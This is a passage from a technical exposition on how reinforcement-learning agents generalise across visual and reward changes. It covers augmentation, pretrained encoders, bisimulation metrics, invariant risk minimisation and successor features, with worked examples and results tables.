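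In the navigation study, random colour distortion helped with some visual changes but not others. Srivastava and colleagues trained a version of PPO on images with random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Under a new sky, which alters the colour balance indoors, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary PPO. With a different-looking goal object, it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 58%. With new surfaces, both succeeded 59% of the time, possibly because the distortion changes a wall's colours but not its pattern.

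### When augmentation removes what the agent needs

Every augmentation relies on the assumption that the distortion doesn't change the best action. If a robot arm must push a puck to the red mark and not the green one, randomising hues breaks this assumption. The network is then trained to give different outputs for images that look the same.

Cherepanov and colleagues may have found a case of this with cropping when they tried five robustness methods on their eight hardest pairs. RAD with random crops, stretched back to full size, failed to learn the game even under training conditions, with a success rate of about 1%. DrQ, SVEA and CURL, which trains its encoder to recognise two crops of the same image, also failed to learn it under those conditions. In the control tasks, by contrast, cropping had roughly tripled the score.

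Their explanation is that the platform game depends on exact positions on the screen. The agent has to judge the distance to an edge and time its jump, and cropping and then stretching the image changes that distance. Some crops cut the character out entirely.

This explanation fits the stretched crops well. RAD with *colour cutout*, which covers random patches with random colours and moves nothing, used the same learning algorithm and succeeded in every training condition. The evidence is weaker for the other three methods because they use different learning algorithms from PPO, and Cherepanov and colleagues don't report running those algorithms without the crops or shifts. The algorithms themselves may have been unsuited to the game. In addition, a simple shift preserves the distance between the character and the edge, as long as both stay in view.

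Colour cutout improved test success on seven of the eight pairs, but the agent was still unreliable. Success rose from 0.06 to 0.34 with seven lookalike shapes, from 0.04 to 0.23 with four added lights, and only from 0.01 to 0.03 with reversed hues. On the eighth pair, where the ground changed from cyan to red, cutout lowered success from 0.32 to 0.04.

### Borrowing an encoder

An encoder trained on a huge collection of photographs might represent a bed the same way whatever the wallpaper, because the photographs include many more walls than an agent sees when it trains in one house. Researchers usually *freeze* such an encoder, keeping its weights fixed while the agent learns to act on its output.

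Srivastava and colleagues tested three. MAE learned by filling in missing parts of pictures, I-JEPA by predicting a compact description of the missing parts, and DINOv2 by a third method that also uses no human labels. The table shows success in the training house, after single changes, and after all changes together:

| Agent | Training house | New goal object | New surfaces | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
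| PPO | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| PPO with colour augmentation | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| PPO with MAE | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| PPO with I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| PPO with DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

DINOv2 more than doubled PPO's success after all changes and raised TD-MPC2's from 0.54 to 0.80. MAE and I-JEPA helped PPO recognise a different-looking goal but made it more sensitive to changes in surfaces. After all changes, PPO with these encoders did little better than ordinary PPO or slightly worse. Pretraining on many images therefore does not by itself make a policy robust to visual changes.

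The study doesn't show whether DINOv2's training method made it less sensitive to surfaces, because DINOv2 was also a larger network and learned from more images than MAE and I-JEPA. Training MAE to reproduce exact pixels may lead it to keep details of texture, but I-JEPA, which doesn't reproduce pixels, was nearly as sensitive to surfaces as MAE. The comparison between the two versions of TD-MPC2 has a similar problem, because the version without DINOv2 received smaller images and three frames at a time instead of one.

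According to Srivastava and colleagues, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that frozen pretrained encoders do not necessarily help model-based agents learn faster or cope better with unfamiliar conditions, while Jones and colleagues (2025) found that they do help when the visual change is severe. Srivastava and colleagues did not test why their result differs from Schneider's, but they suggest three reasons. Schneider's agents had already trained in varied conditions, which may have left less for the encoder to add. Schneider's simulated scenes also looked different from the simulated houses in the navigation study. Finally, the encoder's output passed through only a single linear layer, which may have limited what the agent could extract from it.

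Hansen and colleagues (2023) objected instead that agents which learn their own vision can compete with pretrained encoders if tuned well. The navigation results partly support this. In the training house, no frozen encoder gave PPO or TD-MPC2 a higher success rate than learning its own. After all changes, TD-MPC2 with its own encoder (0.54) beat PPO with MAE or I-JEPA. DreamerV3 with its own encoder (0.62) nearly matched PPO with DINOv2 (0.66), although five of DreamerV3's 25 runs never learned the training house (the columns for single changes leave out these runs). The choice of learning algorithm can thus matter as much as the choice of encoder. But combining a strong algorithm with DINOv2 gave the best result by a wide margin.

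Even that agent depended on how the walls looked. New surfaces lowered its success from 0.99 to 0.89, and with all changes together in the hardest house, its success was between 0.38 and 0.50 across three rounds of testing. Srivastava and colleagues point out that all their agents encode the whole picture, so the input includes the walls as well as the bed, and repainting a wall that fills most of the view changes it. They suggest teaching agents where to look, but haven't tried it. DINOv2 was trained on photographs without any task, so nothing in its training marked the bed as important and the wallpaper as irrelevant.

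## Can an agent learn to ignore everything that does not affect control?

An agent's experience contains information about what matters for its task, unlike the photographs used to train DINOv2. Repainting a wall changes neither the rewards nor the effects of any action, whereas moving the bed changes where the agent must go. An encoder could therefore learn from recorded rewards and transitions which parts of an image to keep. Engineers would then not have to guess the visual changes in advance, which image augmentation requires.

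### Many images, one state

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) describes this situation as a *block Markov decision process*. It has a hidden state $z$, which changes with the agent's actions as in any MDP, and an emission function $q(x \mid z)$, which gives the probability of each image $x$ in that state. A state can produce many images, but each image can come from only one state, so the images form separate blocks, one for each state. A perfect encoder would map every image to the state that produced it. Under some further conditions, the amount of data an agent needs depends on the number of hidden states rather than the number of possible images.

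A single photograph of a sliding puck violates the condition because it doesn't show the puck's speed, so researchers usually treat several consecutive frames as one image.

The hidden state in a block MDP still includes everything in the picture, such as the current frame of a television behind the robot arm. An *exogenous* block MDP splits it into a part $s$ that matters for the task and noise $\xi$ that evolves independently of the agent:

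$$p(s',\xi' \mid s,\xi,a) = p(s' \mid s,a)\;p(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

The reward depends only on $s$ and the action. The television is part of $\xi$, since its next frame follows from the current one whatever the arm does. The ideal encoder would output $s$ and discard $\xi$, but the agent has to learn to tell them apart.

### Bisimulation

Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. This definition refers to itself, but a simple algorithm computes the groups. It starts with all states in one group and repeatedly splits any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their probabilities of reaching the other groups, until nothing changes.

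Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, object that this test is too strict. If one state leads to a reward with probability 0.500 and another with probability 0.501, they belong to different groups, although an agent could safely treat them alike. They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance, the *bisimulation metric*. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives it in a convenient form:

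$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Bigl( |R(s_1,a) - R(s_2,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\bigl(P(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_2,a)\bigr) \Bigr)$$

Here $R$ is the expected reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next states, and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between states, and $W_d$ is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance. Moving a probability of 0.1 between two states at distance 5 adds 0.5 to this total. Since $d$ appears on both sides, one starts with $d = 0$ everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the distances settle.

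Two images can show the arm in the same state but different pictures on the television. Every action then earns the same reward in both and leads to the same distribution over the arm's next states. We can therefore pair the possible next images so that each pair again differs only in the television picture. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two images that differ only in this way, then $D \le 0 + \gamma D$, which is possible only if $D = 0$, so the television has no effect on the metric.

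In a second example, two states differ slightly in how fast a puck is sliding. On the next step, the faster puck will be on the target, for a reward of 1, and the slower one will have stopped just short, for a reward of 0. The episode then ends, and nothing the arm does can change either outcome. The two later states are 1 apart because their rewards differ by 1. Both current states have a reward of 0, so the distance between them is 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Their images may be almost identical, whereas the two television images may differ in most of their pixels.

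Distances in this metric limit differences in value:

$$|V^*(s_1) - V^*(s_2)| \le d(s_1,s_2)$$

where $V^*$ is the value under the best policy. The sliding pucks have values of 0.99 and 0, so here the two sides are equal. The proof follows the repeated computation of $V^*$ and $d$, both starting from zero, when the bound clearly holds. By the Bellman equation, the next estimates of two states' values differ by at most the reward difference plus $\gamma$ times the difference in average next value, for whichever action makes this sum largest. If the bound holds for the next states, moving probability from one to another changes the average value by no more than it costs, so the second part is at most $\gamma W_d$. The bound therefore survives every step. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends it to some problems without discounting.

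States that are close together can thus share one representation with limited error in their values. If we merge all states within a distance $\epsilon$ of a chosen state, values change by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 20. The maximum value is 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is useful only when $\epsilon$ is very small.

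Two states can be far apart and still have similar values, because the distance takes the maximum over all actions, including foolish ones. If driving off the road gives a reward of -10 in one state and 0 in another, the two are at least 10 apart, even if no sensible policy would do it. A version that Castro proposed in 2020 therefore compares only what happens under the current policy. The exact metric also takes far too much computation for images. The method of Ferns and colleagues compares every pair of states, and its computation grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states.

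### Training an encoder to match the distance

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, approximate the metric with a neural network. In their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers $z$, its code, and training makes the distance between two codes match the bisimulation distance between the images. Each round has five steps:

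1. Encode the current image, let the policy choose an action, and store the result.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps and pair each one with a step from a shuffled copy of the batch.
3. Update the policy with soft actor-critic.
4. Update the encoder to reduce the loss below.
5. Update a model $\hat P$ that predicts the next code as a Gaussian distribution.

$$J = \Bigl( \|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\bigl(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i,a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j,a_j)\bigr) \Bigr)^2$$

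The bars mark codes that the update holds fixed. $W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for Gaussians. Suppose two images of the same posture have codes 3 apart, their rewards are equal, and the model predicts next codes 2 apart. The target distance is then 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the update moves the codes closer together. This tends to bring the predictions closer too, which lowers the next target.

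Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots with videos playing in the background. On plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing the image generally did best. With videos, DBC did much better than the reconstruction methods. An agent trained with coloured circles drifting behind the robot also coped with videos it had never seen. In a driving simulator, DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic alone and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains its codes to predict the reward and the next code. The driving comparison is weak evidence because each method had only three training runs.

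The loss also differs from the theory in a way that can push equivalent images apart. Suppose the arm is in the same state in two stored steps but the television shows different pictures, and the policy is equally likely to choose a push that earns 1 or a push that earns 0. Half the time the two stored rewards differ, which makes the target distance at least 1, although the true distance is 0. RAP, a later method by Chen and Pan, corrects the reward term by subtracting the variance of each reward from the average squared difference. In this example the average squared difference is 0.5 and each variance is 0.25, so the corrected difference is 0.

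The model that predicts the next code has a second problem. According to *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), training this model can make DBC keep noise that is correlated over time, such as a television programme.

### A test of five methods

In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) asked whether such methods work because they learn a distance. They compared DBC and four successors, including RAP, with soft actor-critic and DeepMDP, which learn no distance. The study covered 370 combinations of task and noise. In some, the agent received the robot's state with random numbers added, and in others, images with photographs, videos or random pixels in the background.

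They measured how well an encoder filters noise with a *denoising factor*. Let $\text{Pos}$ be the average distance between the codes of two observations that share a task state but have different noise, and $\text{Neg}$ the average distance between the codes of two observations drawn at random. The factor is

$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}$$

If these distances are 1 and 3, the factor is 0.5. The factor is 1 for a perfect encoder and 0 for one that responds to noise as strongly as to everything else.

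DBC did worst of all seven methods. SimSR, another of the successors, was best with state measurements and RAP with images, but the two methods without a distance were strong competitors. Luo and colleagues then looked for the cause of SimSR's success. It trains its encoder on *self-prediction*, in which the current code and action must predict the next code, and it also rescales every code to the same length. To see whether rescaling would help the others, they added layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers in a code to a standard average and spread. The table shows returns averaged over their six selected tasks with noisy state measurements, where the maximum is 1,000:

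| Method | Learns a distance | Self-prediction | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | no | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | no | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | yes | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP with layer normalisation matched SimSR without learning any distance. SimSR did worse when Luo and colleagues removed its self-prediction. But self-prediction and normalisation are not sufficient, since DBC had both and still did badly.

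A separate test used a second encoder that had no influence on the agent's behaviour, so that all methods learned from the same kind of data. Training this encoder only to match a distance filtered out some noise, but training it only on self-prediction filtered out more. Adding a distance to self-prediction generally did not help further.

These results cast doubt on DBC's extra distance term, at least for simulated robots trained with soft actor-critic, the only learning algorithm the study used. They do not refute bisimulation as a goal. DeepMDP has the same goal as DBC but does not measure distances, since a code that predicts the reward and its own next value meets the two conditions in the definition of bisimilar states.

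The results also cast doubt on some earlier evidence. The usual test in this line of work uses greyscale videos as the background, and Luo and colleagues found this hardly more difficult than a plain one. Performance dropped more with colour videos when the agent met new ones after training. All methods generalised poorly from one fixed photograph to another, probably because a background that never changes gives the encoder no examples of what to ignore.

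### Replacing pixel reconstruction

World models face the same problem more severely. Dreamer trains its latent state, a compact code for the history so far, partly by reconstructing the image from it. A television fills many pixels, so this training pushes Dreamer to use much of its capacity to encode the programme. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation distance to a world model that predicts codes instead of pixels. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) drops both image reconstruction and the bisimulation distance.

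Their method, VIBES, tests whether the latent state $z_t$ contains enough information to predict the reward and the next latent state. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{p_{\text{adv}}(z_t \mid h_t)} + \log p_{\text{model}}(r_t \mid z_t, a_t)\Bigr]$$

The first term compares two predictions of the next latent state. The model in the numerator predicts it from only the previous latent state and action, while a second network in the denominator, the *adversary*, predicts it from $h_t$, the history of all earlier images, actions and latent states. The second term favours accurate reward predictions.

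If the encoder records a puck's position but not its speed, the adversary can calculate the speed from earlier images and predict the next position better than the model can. If the adversary gives the actual next latent state a probability density of 8 and the model gives it 2, the term is log(2/8) = −1.39. The encoder can avoid this penalty by recording the speed. Leaving out the television incurs no penalty, because the next latent state then doesn't depend on the programme, and seeing it doesn't improve the adversary's prediction.

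But an encoder that records everything, including the television, can also satisfy both terms. VIBES pushes the encoder to discard information by limiting how much it can transmit. It does this by adding a fixed amount of noise to each latent state and keeping the state's average at a fixed length. Freed and colleagues prove that if the model can make both predictions exactly, and the training data cover all histories and actions, the best encoder groups histories in a way that satisfies the definition of bisimulation. Their own noisy encoder can't be exact, and no theorem shows that it will discard distractors.

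They tested it on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with background videos that had not appeared in training. They also used two tasks in which a simulated arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of photographs of real rooms. The table shows average returns. HRSSM is a 2024 world model that also uses bisimulation.

| Method | Distracting Control Suite | Lift cube | Turn tap |
|---|---|---|---|
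| VIBES | 701 | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 509 | 365 |
| VIBES with pixel reconstruction | 417 | not tested | not tested |
| HRSSM | 599 | 284 | 278 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 607 | 851 |
| DBC | 68 | not tested | not tested |

The two modified versions of VIBES help to explain its lead over DreamerV3 on the Distracting Control Suite. The version that reconstructs pixels but is otherwise unchanged scored 417, so about 140 points of the lead come from other design differences and about 280 from the new objective. Without the adversary, VIBES keeps most of the objective's benefit. It still has to predict the reward and its own next latent state, the combination that worked for DeepMDP.

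VIBES had its largest lead over the earlier methods on a task where an arm must reach a randomly placed target, scoring 930 against 598 for HRSSM, the best earlier method. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods concentrate on what the agent's actions can change. The arm's movements don't change the target's position, but the reward depends on it. On Walker, though, VIBES scored 574, below the 639 of the version with pixel reconstruction.

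With the arm and the photographs, VIBES scored lower on average than DreamerV3, but the differences were not statistically significant with six runs per method. VIBES had 3.3 million learned parameters, compared with 10.5 million for DreamerV3. It also ignored the background better. Freed and colleagues found the five most similar latent states for each image of the cube task and checked how many came from the same room. The share was 41% for DreamerV3 and 8% for VIBES. An encoder that ignored the room entirely would score about 1%.

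Better filtering therefore didn't produce a higher return here. This may be because each photograph stayed fixed for a whole episode, so a large enough model could record the room and still have capacity left for the cube. A much smaller DreamerV3 scored far lower (435 and 105), which fits this explanation, although a small model might do worse for other reasons too.

VIBES needs no image augmentation, and it learned faster than DreamerV3 on a simulated 100-link snake without camera input. All of these tests were in simulation. The encoder keeps only the information that one reward depends on, so it may have to be retrained for a different reward.

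### Why one environment may not be enough

A television that changes independently of the arm is easy to recognise as noise. The shadow in the previous section's example is harder to recognise, because under the training lamp it was always exactly where the puck was. An encoder that encodes the shadow and ignores the puck passes every test described so far, and more data from the same room would not reveal the mistake. Its codes predict the reward and one another, and they don't depend on the television.

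Wang and colleagues train their encoder to predict future codes so that it will discard details such as a robot's shadow. But a shadow moves as predictably as the robot, so prediction alone does not train the encoder to discard it. To learn to ignore the shadow, the agent needs experience under at least one other light source.

*Invariant causal prediction*, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses such differences between environments to look for variables that predict a target by the same rule in every environment. The rule connecting the puck's position to the reward is the same under both lamps, while the rule for the shadow changes.

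*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies this to families of environments that share states, dynamics and rewards but produce different observations. The method first finds the variables that directly cause the reward, then the causes of those variables, and so on. The earlier causes matter because an agent maximises the return, not just the next reward. In CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting later rewards also requires their speeds. If each environment changes only one variable, and variables affect one another only from one step to the next, the resulting set contains what an agent needs in every environment of the family.

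In a small test, the observation had three variables, and the third was a noisy copy of the second one's previous value. Trained on three environments, the method correctly kept the first two variables. When Zhang, Lyle and colleagues then set the third to new values, a predictor that used only the selected variables was unaffected, while one that used all three made large errors. But the method may have to search every subset of the variables. Thirty variables have about a billion subsets, and an image has thousands of pixels.

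For images, the method therefore trains two encoders, one for what the environments share and one for what is specific to each. The two codes together must predict the next image, and the shared code must also predict the reward. The method also trains a classifier to identify an image's environment from the shared code, and trains the shared encoder to make that classifier fail. After training on a simulated robot with two background colours, the method predicted the dynamics under new colours better than a model trained on the pooled data. It also helped an imitation-learning policy generalise to a new camera angle.

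Their test with full reinforcement learning used state measurements from CartPole. They added misleading copies of the state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other, and tested with copies multiplied by 3. Their method had a much smaller generalisation gap than ordinary training. These are modest changes, and none of the experiments trained a policy by reinforcement learning from images.

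### Invariant risk minimisation

The best-known method for learning such features from raw data is *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It trains an encoder $\phi$ and a linear predictor $w$ to minimise the total error $\sum_e R^e(w^\top \phi)$ over all training environments $e$, under one condition:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w^\top \phi) \quad \text{for every } e$$

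In every environment, the shared predictor must do at least as well as any other predictor that uses these features. This is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty for any environment in which changing $w$ slightly would reduce the error.

Suppose a program must decide whether a puck should go right ($y = 1$) or left ($y = -1$). A blurry camera measures the positions of the puck and a shadow. The puck's position averages $y$ in every room, while the shadow's averages $2y$ in room A and $y$ in room B. All measurements have independent noise with variance 1. For a single measurement with mean $my$ and variance $v$, the best weight is $2m/v$. The best weight for the shadow by itself is therefore 4 in room A and 2 in room B, so IRM rejects it. The best weight for the puck by itself is 2 in both rooms, so IRM accepts it.

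Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that in a linear model, apart from some unlikely coincidences, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than features that vary between them. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest error uses features that won't carry over to new environments.

To see why, suppose the puck also has a second misleading feature, a reflection that averages $y$ in room A and $2y$ in room B. The shadow and the reflection each fail the test alone. But their sum averages $3y$ with variance 2 in both rooms, so its best weight is 3 in both, and it passes. The sum gives the right answer 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the puck's own position, so IRM is likely to use it. In a new room where the shadow averages $-2y$ and the reflection $-y$, the sum is right only 2% of the time. A third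 training room where the shadow averages $2y$ and the reflection $-y$ could have exposed the error, because no combination of the two has the same best weight in all three rooms.

Images may contain hundreds of features that vary between environments, but Zhang, Lyle and colleagues used only two or three training environments in their experiments. They also tried IRM and found it very hard to tune. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show that the practical version of IRM can miss the right features even in very simple problems with unlimited data, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training.

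Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a stronger result for nonlinear encoders. There is an encoder that is almost optimal under the practical version of IRM because it uses the right features on nearly all the training data. In environments that differ enough from those in training, it relies on the misleading features, as an ordinary learner would. If the relationship between these features and the correct label reverses, it is almost always wrong. The proof concerns classifiers rather than agents, and it does not show that training will find such an encoder. To rule one out, the training environments must cover roughly the whole range of possible variation, and in that case Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do just as well.

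## Can knowledge gained under one reward be reused for another?

An encoder that keeps only what one reward depends on may discard what the next reward requires. A value function is tied even more closely to its reward, because it stores only a total. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each apple it picks up and loses 1 for each pear, and that it values its current state at 8 (ignoring discounting). It may expect eight apples, or ten apples and two pears. If pears are now worth +1, the correct value is 8 in the first case and 12 in the second, but the old value function can't distinguish the two cases. The dynamics haven't changed, so the agent's predictions about which fruit it will pick up still hold, but it can reuse them only if it stores them separately from what the fruit is worth.

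### Counting future visits

For a fixed policy, let $R$ be the list of rewards for being in each state and $P$ the matrix of transition probabilities. The Bellman equation $V = R + \gamma P V$ then has the solution

$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R = M R, \qquad M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The entry $M(s,s')$ is the discounted number of visits to state $s'$ that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, called $M$ the *successor representation* and showed that the usual methods for learning values can also learn it.

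Suppose a robot walks through rooms A, B and C in order, and then the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the row of $M$ for room A is (1, 0.9, 0.81). If room C gives a reward of 1, the value of A is 0.81. If the reward moves to room B, the value of A becomes 0.9, which can be calculated from the same row without the robot walking through the rooms again.

The matrix has an entry for every pair of states, so a million states would need $10^{12}$ entries. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore count features instead of states. They describe each step by a short list of numbers $\phi(s,a,s')$, such as one that is 1 when the agent picks up an apple and another that is 1 when it picks up a pear. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, $r = \phi^\top w$, and a new task is simply a new list of weights $w$. The *successor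 features* of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted feature totals to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\Bigr], \qquad Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The second equation expresses the old policy's value under any weights as a dot product. Successor features also satisfy a Bellman equation in which $\phi$ takes the place of the reward, so an agent can learn them the same way it learns values. If the agent isn't given the new weights, it can estimate them from a few observed rewards by regression.

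### Combining old policies

Knowing what an old policy would earn doesn't yet give a good policy for the new task. Suppose an agent has learned one policy for collecting apples and another for collecting pears, and must now go left or right. The table shows the successor features of each choice, and its value under three rewards:

| First action, then policy | Apples, pears | Value if apples = 1 | Value if pears = 1 | Value if apples = 1, pears = −1 |
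|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then apple policy | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Right, then apple policy | 0.6, 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Left, then pear policy | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Right, then pear policy | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Both old policies go left under their own rewards. But if apples are worth 1 and pears −1, the highest value in the last column is 0.6, for going right, so the agent should go right instead.

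This rule is called *generalised policy improvement*. In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its $n$ old policies:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_{i} Q^{\pi_i}_w(s,a)$$

If the values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every old policy in every state. To see why, suppose the agent applies the rule for one step and then follows whichever old policy gave the highest value. This earns at least as much as following any one old policy throughout. For the same reason, applying the rule again at the second step, and at every later step, can't lower the return.

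The combined policy can also be strictly better than any of the policies it combines, because it may start along one policy's route and finish along another's. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a commuter who knows three routes to the office. One passes a café with good food, another passes a café with good coffee, and the third detours through a park and then passes both. On a day when food and coffee both matter, the commuter takes the first route to the food café, then switches to the third to reach the coffee café without going through the park.

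How far the combined policy $\pi$ can fall short of the best policy for the new reward depends on how similar the old rewards were:

$$Q^*_w(s,a) - Q^\pi_w(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \|w - w_j\| + \epsilon\Bigr)$$

Here $\min_j \|w - w_j\|$ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has learned an optimal policy. This distance times $\phi_{\max}$, the greatest length of a feature vector, is an upper bound on how much the two rewards can differ on one step. The error in the stored value estimates is at most $\epsilon$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, as in the simulation lemma.

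With $\gamma = 0.95$, exact values and at most one fruit per step, the apple collector loses at most 2 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 4 when the reward for pears changes from 0 to −0.1. If the reward changes to −1 instead, the bound is 40. Values then lie between −20 and 20, so they can't differ by more than 40 anyway and the bound guarantees nothing. Only the comparison with the old policies remains useful.

### What the experiments found

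Barreto, Dabney and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms and 12 objects of three kinds. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room and could pick up objects on the way. Each kind of object had a reward between −1 and 1, which changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks. Their method's average return was more than twice that of a method that sometimes follows old policies while learning a new one. The second method's return was about twice that of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learned each task from scratch.

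A version that learned its own features during the first 20 tasks also did well. It later improved faster than the version with exact features, possibly because the learned features were active in most states and gave the agent more to learn from. Without generalised policy improvement, successor features gave the agent a head start, but it eventually performed about as well as the policy-reuse method, which suggests that the larger lasting benefit came from combining policies.

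In a second test, an agent controlling a simulated two-jointed arm trained on four targets and improved on eight others at the same time. This is less impressive than it seems, because the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent could learn to predict the arm's distance from a test target before being rewarded for moving there.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for hand-made features by using the rewards of earlier tasks as features. If the agent has learned one task that rewards hats and another that rewards balloons, those two rewards can serve as features for a task that rewards hats and penalises balloons. The successor features are then the value functions of each old policy under each old reward.

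They tested this in a 3D room with four kinds of object, which the agent saw only through a first-person camera. After training on a few basic tasks with no negative rewards, the agent had good policies for new combinations of those tasks almost immediately, including some that required it to avoid objects. Agents that fine-tuned a pretrained network or learned from scratch took much longer, though on some tasks they eventually did as well or better. Starting with the combined policy and continuing to learn gave the best results on nearly all tasks.

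The same pattern appeared in the 2020 experiment, which used a simple grid containing coffee and food. An agent that had learned to seek each separately could immediately seek coffee while avoiding food, but Q-learning eventually performed better. Old policies provide a quick start, but an agent may still need practice to find the best policy.

### Rewards the features can't express

A weighted sum of features can express only some rewards. In the puck experiment, the reward was 0 within 7 cm of the target and −1 outside. If the only feature is the puck's distance from the target, no weight produces that sudden change. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues extend the error bound to such cases by adding the largest difference between the true reward and its best approximation, also multiplied by $2/(1-\gamma)$.

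One experiment in the 3D room used basic tasks that could represent only rewards in which the third and fourth kinds of object were worth the same. On new tasks where their rewards differed, this limitation sometimes hurt performance but usually had little effect. The loss can be much smaller than the bound because a policy often remains good even when the reward estimate is wrong.

*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more flexible form. Its agent predicts how often each feature value will occur, not just the total:

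$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{\phi} \xi^\pi(s,a,\phi)\, R(\phi)$$

Here $\xi^\pi(s,a,\phi)$ is the discounted number of future steps with feature value $\phi$. If the agent knows how often the puck will be 5 cm or 10 cm from the target, it can calculate the value of any reward based on distance. But it can't evaluate a reward that depends on the puck's colour if the features don't record colour.

### Policies that never go there

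Even perfect features don't help if the old policies never do anything useful for the new task. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues give the example of basic tasks that all have negative rewards. The features could still express a positive reward for hats, but the best policy in every basic task would be to stand still. If the nearest hat is three steps away, taking one step in any direction and then standing still collects nothing. Generalised policy improvement looks only one action beyond what the old policies do, so it gives every action a value of 0 and the agent has no reason to set off.

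*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also objects that successor features describe only one policy. If the goal moves to another corner of a grid, the features learned for the old route are only a starting point for learning the new one. When the reward and the best policy change only slightly, the old features are likely to remain nearly correct.

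The choice of training tasks therefore matters. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) selects weights to train on one after another, aiming for a set of policies sufficient for every reward the features can express. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists as a limitation that successor features alone don't yield an optimal policy for an arbitrary new reward. Forward-backward representations, a later approach, learn features and policies together for a whole range of rewards.

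### When the dynamics change too

Successor features separate the reward from the dynamics, but their predictions still depend on the dynamics. Suppose a wind now blows the fruit-picking agent left half the time when it tries to go right, and has no effect after that move. With the apple policy, going right now leads on average to 0.75 apples and 0.25 pears, which is worth 0.5 if pears count −1. The stored features still predict 0.6 apples and no pears. Changing the weights can't correct this, because the error is in the predicted counts.

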